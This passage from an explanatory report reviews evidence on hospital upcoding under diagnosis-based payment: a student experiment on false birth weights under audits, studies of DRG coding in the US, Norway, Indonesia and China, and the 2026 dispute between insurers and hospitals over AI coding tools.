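For the 1,500-gram baby, detectable lies fell from 76 to 8 percent, but most of the students who gave them up switched to safe lies, which rose from 20 to 75 percent. Honesty rose only from 4 to 17 percent. Each step in the rise of safe lies falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p-values between 0.06 and 0.12), but the steps all go in the same direction and add up to 55 percentage points, so the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. The earlier Bonn data showed the same pattern. The working-paper version, *Dishonesty in healthcare practice* (Hennig-Schmidt, Jürges and Wiesen, 2018), calls the safe lies "partial dishonesty"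 and reports that they increased when audits and fines were introduced.

The audits still saved money because the safe lie also cost the payer less. Groß calculates that overpayment for the 1,500-gram baby fell from 200 cents without audits to 77 cents in the strictest condition. For the 1,250-gram baby, where a safe lie already earned the full gain, overpayment fell only from 164 to 137 cents. An insurer that counted only the lies it caught would greatly overestimate how honest its hospitals had become, and developers who monitor AI models could make the same mistake.

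Adding a fine to the 10 percent audit raised honesty about the babies of 1,300 to 1,400 grams by 33 percentage points, even though a student who cared only about average earnings should have kept lying. Groß and colleagues chose the 75 percent audit rate as the level at which such a student would stop telling detectable lies. They suggest that a fine signals that lying is wrong. Students may also just have disliked the risk of losing everything, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether being caught often would have been enough, because it had no frequent audit without a fine.

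Actual German penalties have been much milder. Until 2020, according to Groß, a hospital that overbilled only had to repay the difference. A reform then added a fine, which for the first year was 10 percent of the difference, with a minimum of 300 euros. For a false weight just below 1,500 grams, the fine would be about 1,340 euros at 2010 prices. If this fine were the only penalty beyond repayment, lying would remain profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeded 91 percent (1 ÷ 1.1). For a lie of 20 grams, that chance is close to zero.

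### What student subjects can show

The experiment is good evidence about the direction of the effect because students in different conditions faced the same babies and prices, and the experimenters could see every lie. One weakness is that the two middle-sized comparisons include students from different places and times. The audit without a fine and the 75 percent audit took place only in Cologne, while most students in the other two conditions were from Bonn, several years earlier. This is a modest concern, because Groß and colleagues found no significant differences between the two cities in students' characteristics or behaviour.

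The laboratory percentages are unlikely to carry over to hospitals. The students kept the few euros they earned, whereas a false weight on a ward can bring in more than 10,000 euros, all of which goes to the hospital. The students also had no colleagues who might notice, no career to lose and only six decisions to make. Without an audit, three-quarters of them reported a weight for the 1,500-gram baby that was low enough to cross two cutoffs. A discrepancy of that size would stand out on a ward, where staff weigh newborns regularly, and the German records show mainly shifts of a few grams.

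Behaviour in such games is somewhat related to behaviour elsewhere. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite a public transport experiment by Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), who report that cheating in the laboratory predicts fraud in the field. This supports using students to compare audit rules, but it is weaker evidence of how often midwives lie. The student experiment also can't test the most interesting claim from the national records, that staff prefer to lie for the babies who will cost the most, because the students knew only each baby's weight.

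## Hospital records: diagnosis codes when prices change

Diagnosing a patient takes more judgement than weighing a baby. Two honest doctors may disagree about whether a breathless patient has acute respiratory failure. Most diagnoses also aren't measured on a scale, so researchers can't look for bunching. Instead, they test whether money affects coding by tracking what hospitals record when the price gap between two neighbouring codes changes.

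Researchers can learn little from ordinary price changes about whether prices affect coding, because payers recalculate prices from hospitals' past costs. If pneumonia patients become sicker, hospitals will record more complications and the price will also rise, even though the higher price didn't cause the change in coding. Researchers need a natural experiment, in this case a rule change that alters a price gap for reasons unrelated to changes in the cost of care. They can then compare codes whose gap changed a lot with those whose gap changed little.

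### The age rule that Medicare dropped in 1988

Until 1988, Medicare had 95 pairs of DRGs, with both codes in each pair covering the same diagnosis. The better-paid "top" code was for patients with complications and for everyone aged 70 or over. The "bottom" code was for younger patients without complications. In 1987, analysts found that complications made patients much more expensive to treat but that being over 69 did not. Medicare therefore dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, prices rose by 11.3 percent for top codes and fell by 6.2 percent for bottom codes (Dafny and Dranove, 2006, *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*).

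Their figures for the three most common pairs show what this did to the value of a recorded complication. The dollar amounts apply a typical 1988 base payment of $3,165 to both years' weights:

| Diagnosis | Gap under 1987 weights | Gap under 1988 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis and asthma | $429 | $840 |
| Irregular heartbeat | $513 | $830 |
| Nutritional and metabolic disorders | $407 | $1,098 |

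*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studied this reform, which caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. The data were a 20 percent sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). Hospitals moved more patients into the top codes where the price gap had widened more, and this earned them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly.

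The comparison between pairs matters because the reform also gave honest hospitals a reason to record more complications. Under the old rule, a 75-year-old was already in the top code, so hospitals gained nothing by recording a complication. After the age rule was removed, they had to record the complication to receive the top price, so even hospitals that coded truthfully were likely to record somewhat more.

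Dafny then looked for changes in admissions and treatment. If hospitals had sought out the patients who had become more profitable, admissions for those diagnoses should have grown, but she found little sign that they had. She also found little evidence of more intensive treatment, measured by total costs, length of stay, operations and days in intensive care, except for elective diagnoses.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with an irregular heartbeat and records 60 of them under the top code. After the price change, it records 70 out of 100 under that code, but patients stay as long and receive the same procedures as before. This is a reporting response, because only the coding has changed. The national data showed a similar pattern, but they do not show whether the additional top codes were false.

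Dafny found strong evidence that hospitals spent the extra income on patients in all DRGs, not only those whose prices had risen. Gross, Sacarny and colleagues (2021), in *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior*, studied the later move to severity tiers. They predicted each hospital's gain or loss by applying the new rules to its earlier patients, so later changes in coding could not distort the prediction. For every $1,000 rise in a hospital's average Medicare payment, its Medicare admissions rose by 14 percent, according to Boston University's *Do Incentives Matter for Hospitals?* (2022). Hospitals may therefore change their coding when the price of a code changes, but expand when their total income rises.

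### For-profit hospitals and new managers

Pneumonia is often hard to distinguish from a group of respiratory infections for which Medicare paid about $2,000 more. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, measured the share of patients with these illnesses whom hospitals assigned to the most expensive diagnosis-related group (DRG). Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 at for-profit hospitals and 37 at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status.

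After lawsuits and bad publicity, the share of lung infection patients given the expensive code fell significantly from 1996 onward. Lawsuits would not have changed how sick the patients were, so the fall is good evidence that hospitals had been using codes they could not defend. Some hospitals may also have become too cautious and stopped using the expensive code for patients who qualified for it.

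Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that location mattered as well as ownership, with non-profit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones almost as likely to upcode as the for-profits.

Dafny and Dranove examined whether hospitals that missed the opportunity to upcode in 1988 came under new management. They defined a hospital's "room to upcode" as roughly the percentage by which its Medicare revenue would grow if it moved every patient in a bottom code to the matching top code. The median rose from 1.3 in 1987 to 6.3 in 1988, then slipped to 5.7 in 1989. In for-profit chains, it fell from 6.0 in 1988 to 4.8 in 1989. The chains used up about a fifth of their room in that year, compared with about a tenth for hospitals generally. No hospital could honestly use all of its room, because many of the patients in bottom codes had no complications.

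Independent hospitals with the most room to upcode were more likely to join a for-profit chain or management company between 1989 and 1992. Only about 3 percent of hospitals joined one, but the chance was 2 to 3 percentage points higher for the top fifth than for the bottom fifth. Dafny and Dranove found no such link before 1988 or after a federal crackdown on fraud in the early 1990s, and none in any period for non-profit chains. After joining for-profit chains, hospitals reduced their room to upcode by about one point more than similar hospitals that stayed independent.

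Only 76 hospitals joined for-profit chains in those four years, so the estimates are imprecise. But the timing is hard to explain without the reform, and the pattern is similar to the one at long-term hospitals bought by chains, which shifted their discharges further towards the payment cutoff after the purchase. Some hospitals were held back by a lack of skill, since upcoding takes trained staff and good software, and some by scruples or fear of prosecution. By contrast, one for-profit chain tied managers' bonuses to the number of complications their hospitals recorded.

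### The move to severity tiers in 2007

The severity tiers that Medicare introduced in late 2007 created more cases in which a different diagnosis code could change a hospital's payment. They also made complications harder to document, because hospitals usually had to show an acute illness or an acute worsening of a chronic one.

The economists Amanda Cook and Susan Averett compared patients' average DRG weight under the new system with the average the old rules would have produced. In their preliminary results, *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018), patients appeared 4 to 6 percent sicker under the new rules. They cautioned that some patients might really have needed more care. Their most conservative published estimate, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Study Data from Bowling Green State University Update Knowledge of Healthcare Economics*, was that upcoding accounted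 for an additional 3 percent of reimbursement. They found upcoding in government, non-profit and for-profit hospitals.

In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) tried to separate two explanations for extra codes. One is bill inflation, in which hospitals record conditions that a thorough audit would reject. The other is that complete coding is costly, so hospitals leave out genuine conditions until higher payments or better technology make recording them worthwhile.

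After the reform, hospitals with electronic records increased their use of high-paying codes by 1.25 percentage points more than other hospitals did, according to the revised abstract by Gowrisankaran and colleagues. The increase came only from non-surgical patients, whose doctors use these systems more than surgeons do. This suggests that the software made documentation easier, but it could also have made inflating codes easier.

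In 2008, Medicare began paying hospitals less when patients acquired certain preventable conditions there, such as infections from urinary catheters. Hospitals with electronic records then reported relatively more of these conditions, even though doing so cost them money. A hospital that was only inflating its bills would have had no reason to do this. This is persuasive evidence that better recording explains part of the increase, but it can't show whether the codes that raised payments were equally accurate.

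### How much of the growth since 2011 came from coding

*Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (2024), by Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, covers almost 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. Unlike most earlier studies, it includes patients with private insurance and with Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

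They used a residual method. They first estimated how likely a patient was to be in the highest severity tier in 2011, given the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurer, existing illnesses, length of stay and hospital. They then applied the 2011 relationship to later patients, adjusting when the diagnosis codes themselves changed, to estimate how many stays would have been in the top tier if hospitals had kept coding as they did in 2011.

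Top-tier stays rose from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, an increase of 41 percent. The model predicted 19.4 for 2019, an increase of 13 percent. That leaves a residual of 4.8 stays per 1,000, about two-thirds of the growth. If all of these stays would otherwise have been in the second-highest tier, they raised payments by about 1.7 percent. Using national spending data, Crespin and colleagues estimate the increase at $14.6 billion in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

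They call the residual "upcoding", by which they mean any systematic shift towards more severe codes, whether or not those codes are accurate. They describe it as an upper bound because it includes everything the model could not explain.

### What else the residual could contain

Some of it could be illness that billing data do not capture. The model had no laboratory results or medical notes, so it could not distinguish between frail and sturdier patients with the same listed diseases.

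Faster treatment could also inflate the residual. The model uses a long stay as a sign of severe illness, so if hospitals began sending equally sick patients home sooner, its estimates of severity would be too low and it would predict too few top-tier stays. Crespin and colleagues let the effect of length of stay vary with a hospital's technology and quality, and the results barely changed. But this check would not fully remove the effect of all hospitals speeding up treatment at the same time.

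The two-thirds figure is not a strict upper bound, because the model could also err in the other direction. It measures existing illness with an index based on recorded diagnoses, and the average index rose by 14 percent from 2011 to 2015 and by 19 percent from 2016 to 2019. If part of that rise came from fuller recording, the model counts a coding change as sicker patients, and the residual is too small. Fuller recording had a similar effect in a Medicare programme to reduce readmissions. A new claim format let hospitals list more diagnoses, which made their patients look sicker and their adjusted readmission rates look better. Allowing for this removed 48 percent of the apparent improvement for the targeted conditions, according to *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019).

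US hospitals adopted a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases in late 2015, which changed the diagnosis codes. So Crespin and colleagues had to start a new baseline in 2016 and assume that upcoding had not changed since 2015.

The strongest sign of a change in recording is in individual codes. Between 2016 and 2019, one code for a sudden worsening of a type of chronic heart failure rose from 2.7 to 20.6 percent of stays in the heart failure group. Illness can hardly have changed that much in three years. However, official guidance in 2017 explained how to use these codes, so many of the new entries may have been correct. Electronic records also spread from 28 to 96 percent of hospitals between 2011 and 2019, well before AI coding tools became common.

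Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare's routine error checks detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent hospital upcoding, and infer that fraud makes up a minority of total upcoding. That is probably right, but the detected amount is a minimum because these checks, like the audits in the birth-weight experiment, miss any false entry that is consistent with the rest of the record.

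### Why Norwegian hospitals barely responded

The main contrary evidence comes from Norway, where most hospitals are public. DRG payments made up 40 to 60 percent of hospital budgets, and fixed grants covered the rest. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016) examined 3.2 million stays from 1999 to 2008 in 76 pairs of complicated and uncomplicated DRGs. It measured the price gap within each pair in DRG points, each worth roughly the cost of an average patient, and scaled the gap by the share of the budget that depended on DRGs.

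Pairs with wider price gaps had a larger share of complicated cases. The share was 14.2 percentage points higher for each additional DRG point in the gap, or about 4 points higher at the average gap of 0.28. But some diseases may have complications that are both more frequent and more expensive, so following the same pair over time is a better test of the effect of price. When a pair's gap widened by one DRG point, its share of complicated cases rose by only 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.8. Gaps typically moved only about 0.09 points from their average, so even the top of that range implies that a typical change raised the share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

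*Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* (Anthun, 2021), a follow-up on individual patients, supports the view that differences between diseases explain much of the first result. With price as the only factor, each extra DRG point raised the odds of a complicated code by 39 percent. After adjustment for age, length of stay and other characteristics, the increase was 15 percent. For 2008 to 2012, with readmissions and deaths also included, the increase was 5 percent.

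Anthun and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak response:

- The price changes may have been too small to matter.
- Surgical patients within a DRG are more alike, leaving less room for tactical coding. For non-surgical pairs alone, the effect of a one-point change was 5.1 percentage points.
- Hospitals may already have recorded nearly all the complications they could justify medically.

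The 2021 follow-up adds that upcoding is close to a zero-sum game between hospitals with the same owner. It also reports that a national committee audits their coding, though the committee typically deducts less than 0.1 percent of hospital budgets.

The size of the price changes is only part of the explanation. In the three common American pairs, the 1988 reform widened the gap by 0.10 to 0.22 points, and the low end of that range is close to the typical Norwegian change. Norway's changes also did not last, which may matter more. The DRG share of budgets went from 50 percent in 2001 to 60, 40, 60 and then 40 percent in 2005. Staff mostly need to be taught only once to find and record complications, so a hospital that had trained them in 2002 had little reason to undo this a year later.

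Hospitals may have responded to the introduction of DRG payment without tracking each year's prices. The long-run figures fit this explanation. Complicated cases rose from 27.9 percent of stays in the paired DRGs in 1999 to 44.0 percent in 2006, then levelled off at 42.5 percent by 2012. But Norway also adopted a new edition of the diagnosis codes in 1999, and learning to use it could have produced some of the rise. The Norwegian result is good evidence that hospitals did not adjust their coding to annual prices, but much weaker evidence that payment had no effect on coding.

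American hospitals also changed their coding little when the gap in payment between high- and low-paying codes changed. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that before the 2007 reform, widening this gap by the payment for an average patient raised the share of high-paying codes by only about 0.6 percentage points. They found no positive effect after the reform.

Indonesia reduced the price gaps between severity levels to discourage upcoding. Chalkley, Hidayat and colleagues (2021), in *The sensitivity of hospital coding to prices*, report that the top-severity price fell on average from 2.9 to 2.1 times the lowest price between 2015 and 2017. They link this to about 15,500 fewer top-severity cases, or 4 percent of the 2015 total, with a larger effect in private hospitals. The study had no comparison group, and insurance coverage was also expanding, but the estimate suggests that moderate price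 changes have small effects.

### How hospital staff choose a code

Billing data cannot show who changes a code or why. For *Drivers and effects of DRG coding abuse based on hot cheese model*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people at five hospitals in Shaanxi Province, China (12 doctors, six coders, two insurance staff and two administrators). The "hot cheese" model treats an organisation's safeguards as layers that can let errors through and also add new ones.

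One interviewee said that when a patient's care costs more than the DRG price, the hospital converts the loss into a deduction from performance pay. The doctor fills in the front page of the medical record, including the main diagnosis. Some doctors knowingly choose a profitable diagnosis, while others misunderstand the rules. Two government rulebooks also differ on the main diagnosis for certain diseases. At one hospital, an interviewee put the doctors' error rate at 12 to 15 percent.

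Coders then review the page and are supposed to correct mistakes, but Liu and colleagues report that some records departments changed correct codes to increase payment. Training intended to improve accuracy could also teach doctors how to upcode without being noticed.

Some staff deliberately chose a lower-paid code. If a patient's care costs far less than the DRG price, the insurer may pay for each item of care instead, so the hospital can earn more by choosing a cheaper DRG and receiving its full price. One doctor also described choosing milder groups because consistently low costs could lead to a lower price the following year. Researchers who count only moves to better-paid codes would miss these choices.

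These accounts come from a few hospitals in one province, and Liu and colleagues did not check them against claims or interview outside regulators. They show how miscoding can happen, but not how often. The pressure to miscode may also be stronger in these hospitals, where losses on a patient directly affect the doctor's pay, than in countries where doctors' pay does not depend on DRG results.

### When fuller coding is correct coding

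An extra code is correct if the patient had the condition, the medical record supports it and the coding rules allow it, whatever the motive for recording it. *Underestimated prevalence of heart failure in hospital inpatients* compared the codes at a German hospital with doctors' discharge letters and heart scans, and found that the codes substantially undercounted patients with heart failure. In Thailand, understaffed hospitals could miss the 30-day coding deadline and lose money they were owed, according to *A qualitative study of DRG coding practice in hospitals*.

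Even accurate coding can make a payer overpay for a time. The price of the top tier reflects the average cost of the patients hospitals used to place there. When hospitals start placing milder patients who also qualify in that tier, the payer pays the old price for them until it recalculates. The new price is then lower, even for hospitals that never changed their coding. Dafny and Dranove point out that Medicare has also responded to upcoding by reducing the annual increase in payments to all hospitals. A hospital that codes cautiously is therefore paid less when its competitors upcode, which gives it a reason to copy them.

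The most direct way to separate upcoding from better recording is to have independent coders read the medical notes without knowing what the hospital billed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* describes how US inspectors did this with a nationally representative sample of Medicare stays from 1988. This method can catch codes that the notes do not support, but like the German coding audits, it cannot catch false entries in the notes themselves.

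## Hospitals that code with AI: evidence from insurance claims

Many US hospitals now use AI to draft doctors' notes and to search patients' records for diagnoses they can bill. Health insurers argue that these tools raise insurers' costs without changing the care patients receive. Hospitals reply that the tools record illnesses that staff used to leave out. Neither side is neutral, because insurers would pay hospitals less if the insurers' argument prevailed.

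### What the tools do

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check and sign. Coding software reads the whole record, including notes, laboratory results and lists of existing problems, and proposes diagnoses for the bill. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that the two reinforce each other, because a longer and more specific note gives the coding software more to find.

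Suppose a woman loses blood during a caesarean and a blood test the next morning shows low haemoglobin, but nobody writes "anaemia" in her record. US coding rules do not let a coder turn a laboratory result into a diagnosis, so the software flags the result and sends her doctor a question about it. If the doctor agrees and records the diagnosis, the hospital adds a code for acute anaemia from blood loss to the bill. The code counts as a complication and can move the stay into a better-paid severity tier.

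Diagnoses based on a single lab value suit automated search. A haemoglobin level is one number in a fixed field, so a program can easily compare every patient's level with a limit, whereas someone must weigh symptoms, scans and history to diagnose heart failure. Finding one complication per stay is often enough to raise the payment tier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the insurers made a similar point about secondary diagnoses that "may be derived from single laboratory values". The hospital only has to find patients whose true number is already past the limit, while a midwife has to change a baby's recorded weight to get it across a cutoff.

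### What the insurers found

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of insurers that together cover more than 100 million people. In September 2026 it published an analysis of its members' hospital claims. Niasse (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, that billing for more severe illness cost the insurers $942 million more over 2024 and 2025 than it would have under the 2023 pattern. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, or about 70 percent. Spread over everyone the insurers cover, the extra cost is less than $5 per person per year.

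Among patients having major bowel surgery, codes for a partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but blood transfusions did not.

The association had described an earlier version of this research in more detail in March 2026. For that study, Wennberg and colleagues used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and called a stay "complex" if its payment tier reflected a complication. They then separated the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth in complex stays from the rest. Their quarterly figures include these:

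| Share of stays coded as complex | Spring 2022 | Spring 2023 | Spring 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| All other hospitals | 51.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 55.4% |

These hospitals were chosen for their fast growth, so fast growth is expected, but chance is unlikely to have produced such a steady climb over three years. They started below the other hospitals and then went well past them, so catching up could explain only part of the rise.

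The brief looks most closely at anaemia after childbirth. This time Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by whether the share of maternity patients with the anaemia code had grown by more than 30 percent:

| Share of maternity stays | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
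| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates in the fast-growth hospitals rose by half, though from a low base, and Wennberg and colleagues describe the rates as relatively flat. The increase was much smaller than the tripling of anaemia codes, so severe bleeding clearly did not rise as much as the codes did.

The figures are much weaker evidence about whether the extra women were anaemic. Across all the hospitals in spring 2022, 6.8 percent of maternity patients had the code and 1.0 percent had a transfusion, so at most about one in seven women with the code received one. But doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron, so a missing transfusion is poor evidence that a particular diagnosis was false. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* also notes that the code is ordinary in maternity records, especially after caesareans.

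A chart audit gives better evidence, though from only one hospital system. A Blue Cross insurer examined maternity records at a system that was among the most extreme in the country. The share of its maternity patients with the anaemia code rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the condition. If those cases were typical of the system's 2024 codes, at least 18.8 of the 23.5 percentage points were unsupported. Even if every 2022 code was also unsupported, growth in unsupported codes would still account for about three-quarters of the increase.

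Better recording does not easily explain that. But the insurer chose the hospital, supplied the obstetrician and decided which criteria to apply, and the brief doesn't give the criteria or the number of records. An audit of an extreme case also can't show what happened at ordinary hospitals.

### How strong the link to AI is

Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how much their coding had changed and did not measure which ones used AI. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* says the anaemia finding came from hospitals that had publicly disclosed AI adoption, but the brief defines the groups only by growth. The brief's evidence for AI's role consists of surveys, a list of press releases and timing.

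The surveys show that the tools were spreading. Nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. Of 43 non-profit organisations in another survey that year, 60 percent were testing or had deployed ambient scribes, and 45 percent autonomous coding. A hospital that is testing a tool may use it on very few bills.

The timing gives limited support for AI as the cause, because complex stays were already rising before most of the new tools arrived. The brief places the more significant deployment of AI in 2024 and 2025, but in the fastest-growing hospitals the share of complex stays rose by 4.6 percentage points in the year to spring 2023 and by 3.7 points in the following year. Hospitals had also been moving patients into higher tiers for at least a decade. Some may have bought coding software early, but the brief has no adoption dates to test this.

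The cost estimates have the same limitation. Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending with what insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level, so their estimate includes the whole shift between tiers, whatever caused it. They attribute about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member to coding, or just under two percentage points. In *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wrote that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. The hospital finance association HFMA (2026) made a stronger claim in its summary of the research, that AI coding "drove" the increase.

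The association's staff have been more careful in interviews. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one of two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. According to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, she accepted that correct coding might explain some of the difference but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely.

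Evidence from outside the two industries is thin. The analytics company Trilliant Health found that coding intensity rose by 12 to 20 percentage points at health systems that adopted AI scribes, according to a secondhand account by Skila AI. This is closer to the right comparison because the systems are known to have adopted the tools. But it covers only six large systems, and a system that buys a scribe may be changing its billing in other ways at the same time. AJMC's *AI Billing, GLP-1s Among Forces Driving 9% Health Cost Spike* (2026) cites a PwC finding that about 70 percent of actuaries rank AI-driven revenue optimisation among the top three causes of rising costs, but this reflects the actuaries' opinions and does not measure the effect.

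### What hospitals and billing companies reply

The American Hospital Association argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the September analysis, that hospital patients really are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are.

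The index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, which rises both when patients are sicker and when their conditions are coded more fully, so it can't settle the dispute. Ageing is unlikely to explain why anaemia codes among women giving birth tripled in under three years. On surgical wards, a more plausible explanation is that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, though this would have to affect some hospitals far more than others.

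Billing companies argue, more convincingly, that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The insurers' own data partly support them. In 2022 the fast-growth maternity hospitals recorded anaemia about half as often as other hospitals, so they were probably missing real cases. But catching up with the other hospitals would have raised their recorded anaemia rate to about 8 percent, and it reached 12.3 percent.

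Insurers also earn money from diagnosis codes. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run Medicare coverage, and the government pays them more for members with more recorded illness. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate by MedPAC that insurers' upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* found that medical records did not support the codes in 247 of 271 sampled cases from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama. The auditors deliberately sampled diagnoses at high risk of error, so the error rate across all the insurer's codes would be much lower.

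### Insurers' use of AI on claims

Insurers also use software to reduce bills. An automated rule moves a claim to a cheaper category, which hospitals call downcoding, and the hospital must appeal to get the difference back. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical record and often reverse the decision on appeal. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified human clinician always reviews "any clinical denial" at Blue Cross companies. Both statements could be true if an insurer doesn't count an automatic cut in payment as a clinical denial.

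Other disputes begin after a person has read the record. In the American Hospital Association's *Clinical Validation Audits and the Impact on Hospitals and Health Systems*, a speaker from the AdventHealth hospital group recalled a dispute with a large Florida insurer over sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The insurer's medical director had agreed that the treatment was right. The chief executive of Centene, another insurer, complained to investors that in some places, people arriving at emergency departments with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", according to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*.

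UnitedHealth, the biggest US health insurer, expected AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expected to save about $400 million, PYMNTS reports. Large insurers have announced plans to use more AI against what they consider aggressive coding, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Blame Hospitals’ Use Of AI, ‘Aggressive’ Coding For Price Spikes*.

### How to tell sicker patients, fuller recording and upcoding apart

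All three could raise the number of complex stays, but each predicts a different combination of other results:

| Explanation | Independent review of charts | Hospitals that adopt AI at different times | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | New codes are justified | No jump at adoption | Increases along with the codes |
| Fuller recording | New codes are justified, and older charts contain the same illnesses without codes | Codes jump at adoption | Little change |
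| Upcoding | New codes are not justified | Codes jump at adoption | Little change |

The insurers have relied mainly on evidence about treatment. This is good evidence against the first explanation, at least for anaemia after childbirth, but it can't distinguish between the other two. A hospital that starts recording mild anaemia correctly and one that invents it would both show more anaemia codes without more transfusions.

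With adoption dates, researchers could test whether AI caused the change by comparing hospitals that had just switched on a tool with similar hospitals that switched it on a year or two later. But if a hospital hired extra coding staff in the same month it bought the software, this comparison could not separate the two effects. Randomly choosing which wards of a hospital get the tool first would be a stronger design.

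Distinguishing fuller recording from upcoding again requires a chart review, which here would also have to include charts from before the hospital adopted the tool. The reviewers would need to be unaware of each chart's date. If anaemia was as common in the old charts as in the new ones but staff had rarely coded it, the tool improved the records. Hospitals and insurers would need to agree beforehand on the criteria for each diagnosis, since they already disagree about what counts as sepsis.

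Codes that cost the hospital money offer another test, as they did when hospitals adopted electronic records. These codes should also become more common if AI tools simply make records more complete. If only profitable codes become more common, someone has directed the tools to look for codes that raise revenue.

The new codes are likely to be a mixture of real and false diagnoses, because even accurate software can add both. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 charts, of which 500 contain a real complication that nobody recorded. It finds 95 percent of these, or 475, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,500, or 190. If doctors approve every suggestion, 190 of the 665 new codes, or 29 percent, are false. A hospital could offset this by also searching for existing codes that the record doesn't support, but the search would cost money and reduce the hospital's income.

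### Who the optimizer is

Revenue may or may not affect which codes the software suggests. One vendor could train its software only to predict the codes an expert would assign, while another could rank suggestions by how much each would add to the bill. Researchers can't tell from claims data which kind of software a hospital uses.

Vendors compete on revenue. Wennberg and colleagues quote one that advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician and another that promises a return of five dollars for each dollar spent. According to a published case study, one tool found $11.3 million a year in extra revenue for McLaren Health Care. Software that removed as many codes as it added would have no such figure to advertise. If hospitals choose tools by these numbers, the tools that raise bills most will sell best, even if no engineer designed them to do that.

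The hospital is the best candidate for the optimizer because it picks the tool, decides which suggestions doctors see, submits the bill and keeps the money. It can optimize without anyone intending to file a false claim. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee told state legislators that it did not believe providers were deliberately miscoding, though it thought the software might be overstating how complex their cases were. If a manager sees higher revenue, a doctor sees a plausible question about a low blood count, and a coder sees a signed diagnosis, they can together produce an unsupported code that none of them would have made up alone.

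### A new aim or less friction

Hospitals had an incentive to use higher-paying codes long before they had AI, and AI seems to make it easier to take advantage of that incentive, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC. He thinks many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that others raise the payment even though they are irrelevant to the patient's care.

By lowering the cost of searching, software can make it profitable for a hospital to check almost every chart for new complications, even if the hospital's aim and the price list stay the same. At the Medicare prices for pneumonia given earlier, one minor complication adds $1,516. If it costs $30 for a person to reread a chart, searching is profitable only when at least one chart in 50 yields a new complication. If software does it for 30 cents, one in 5,000 is enough.

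AI may also weaken doctors' scruples. A doctor who would never invent a diagnosis might still approve one that a program suggests with a laboratory result attached. Claims data don't show how often this happens. Measuring it would require records of which suggestions doctors saw, how long they spent on them and how many they rejected.

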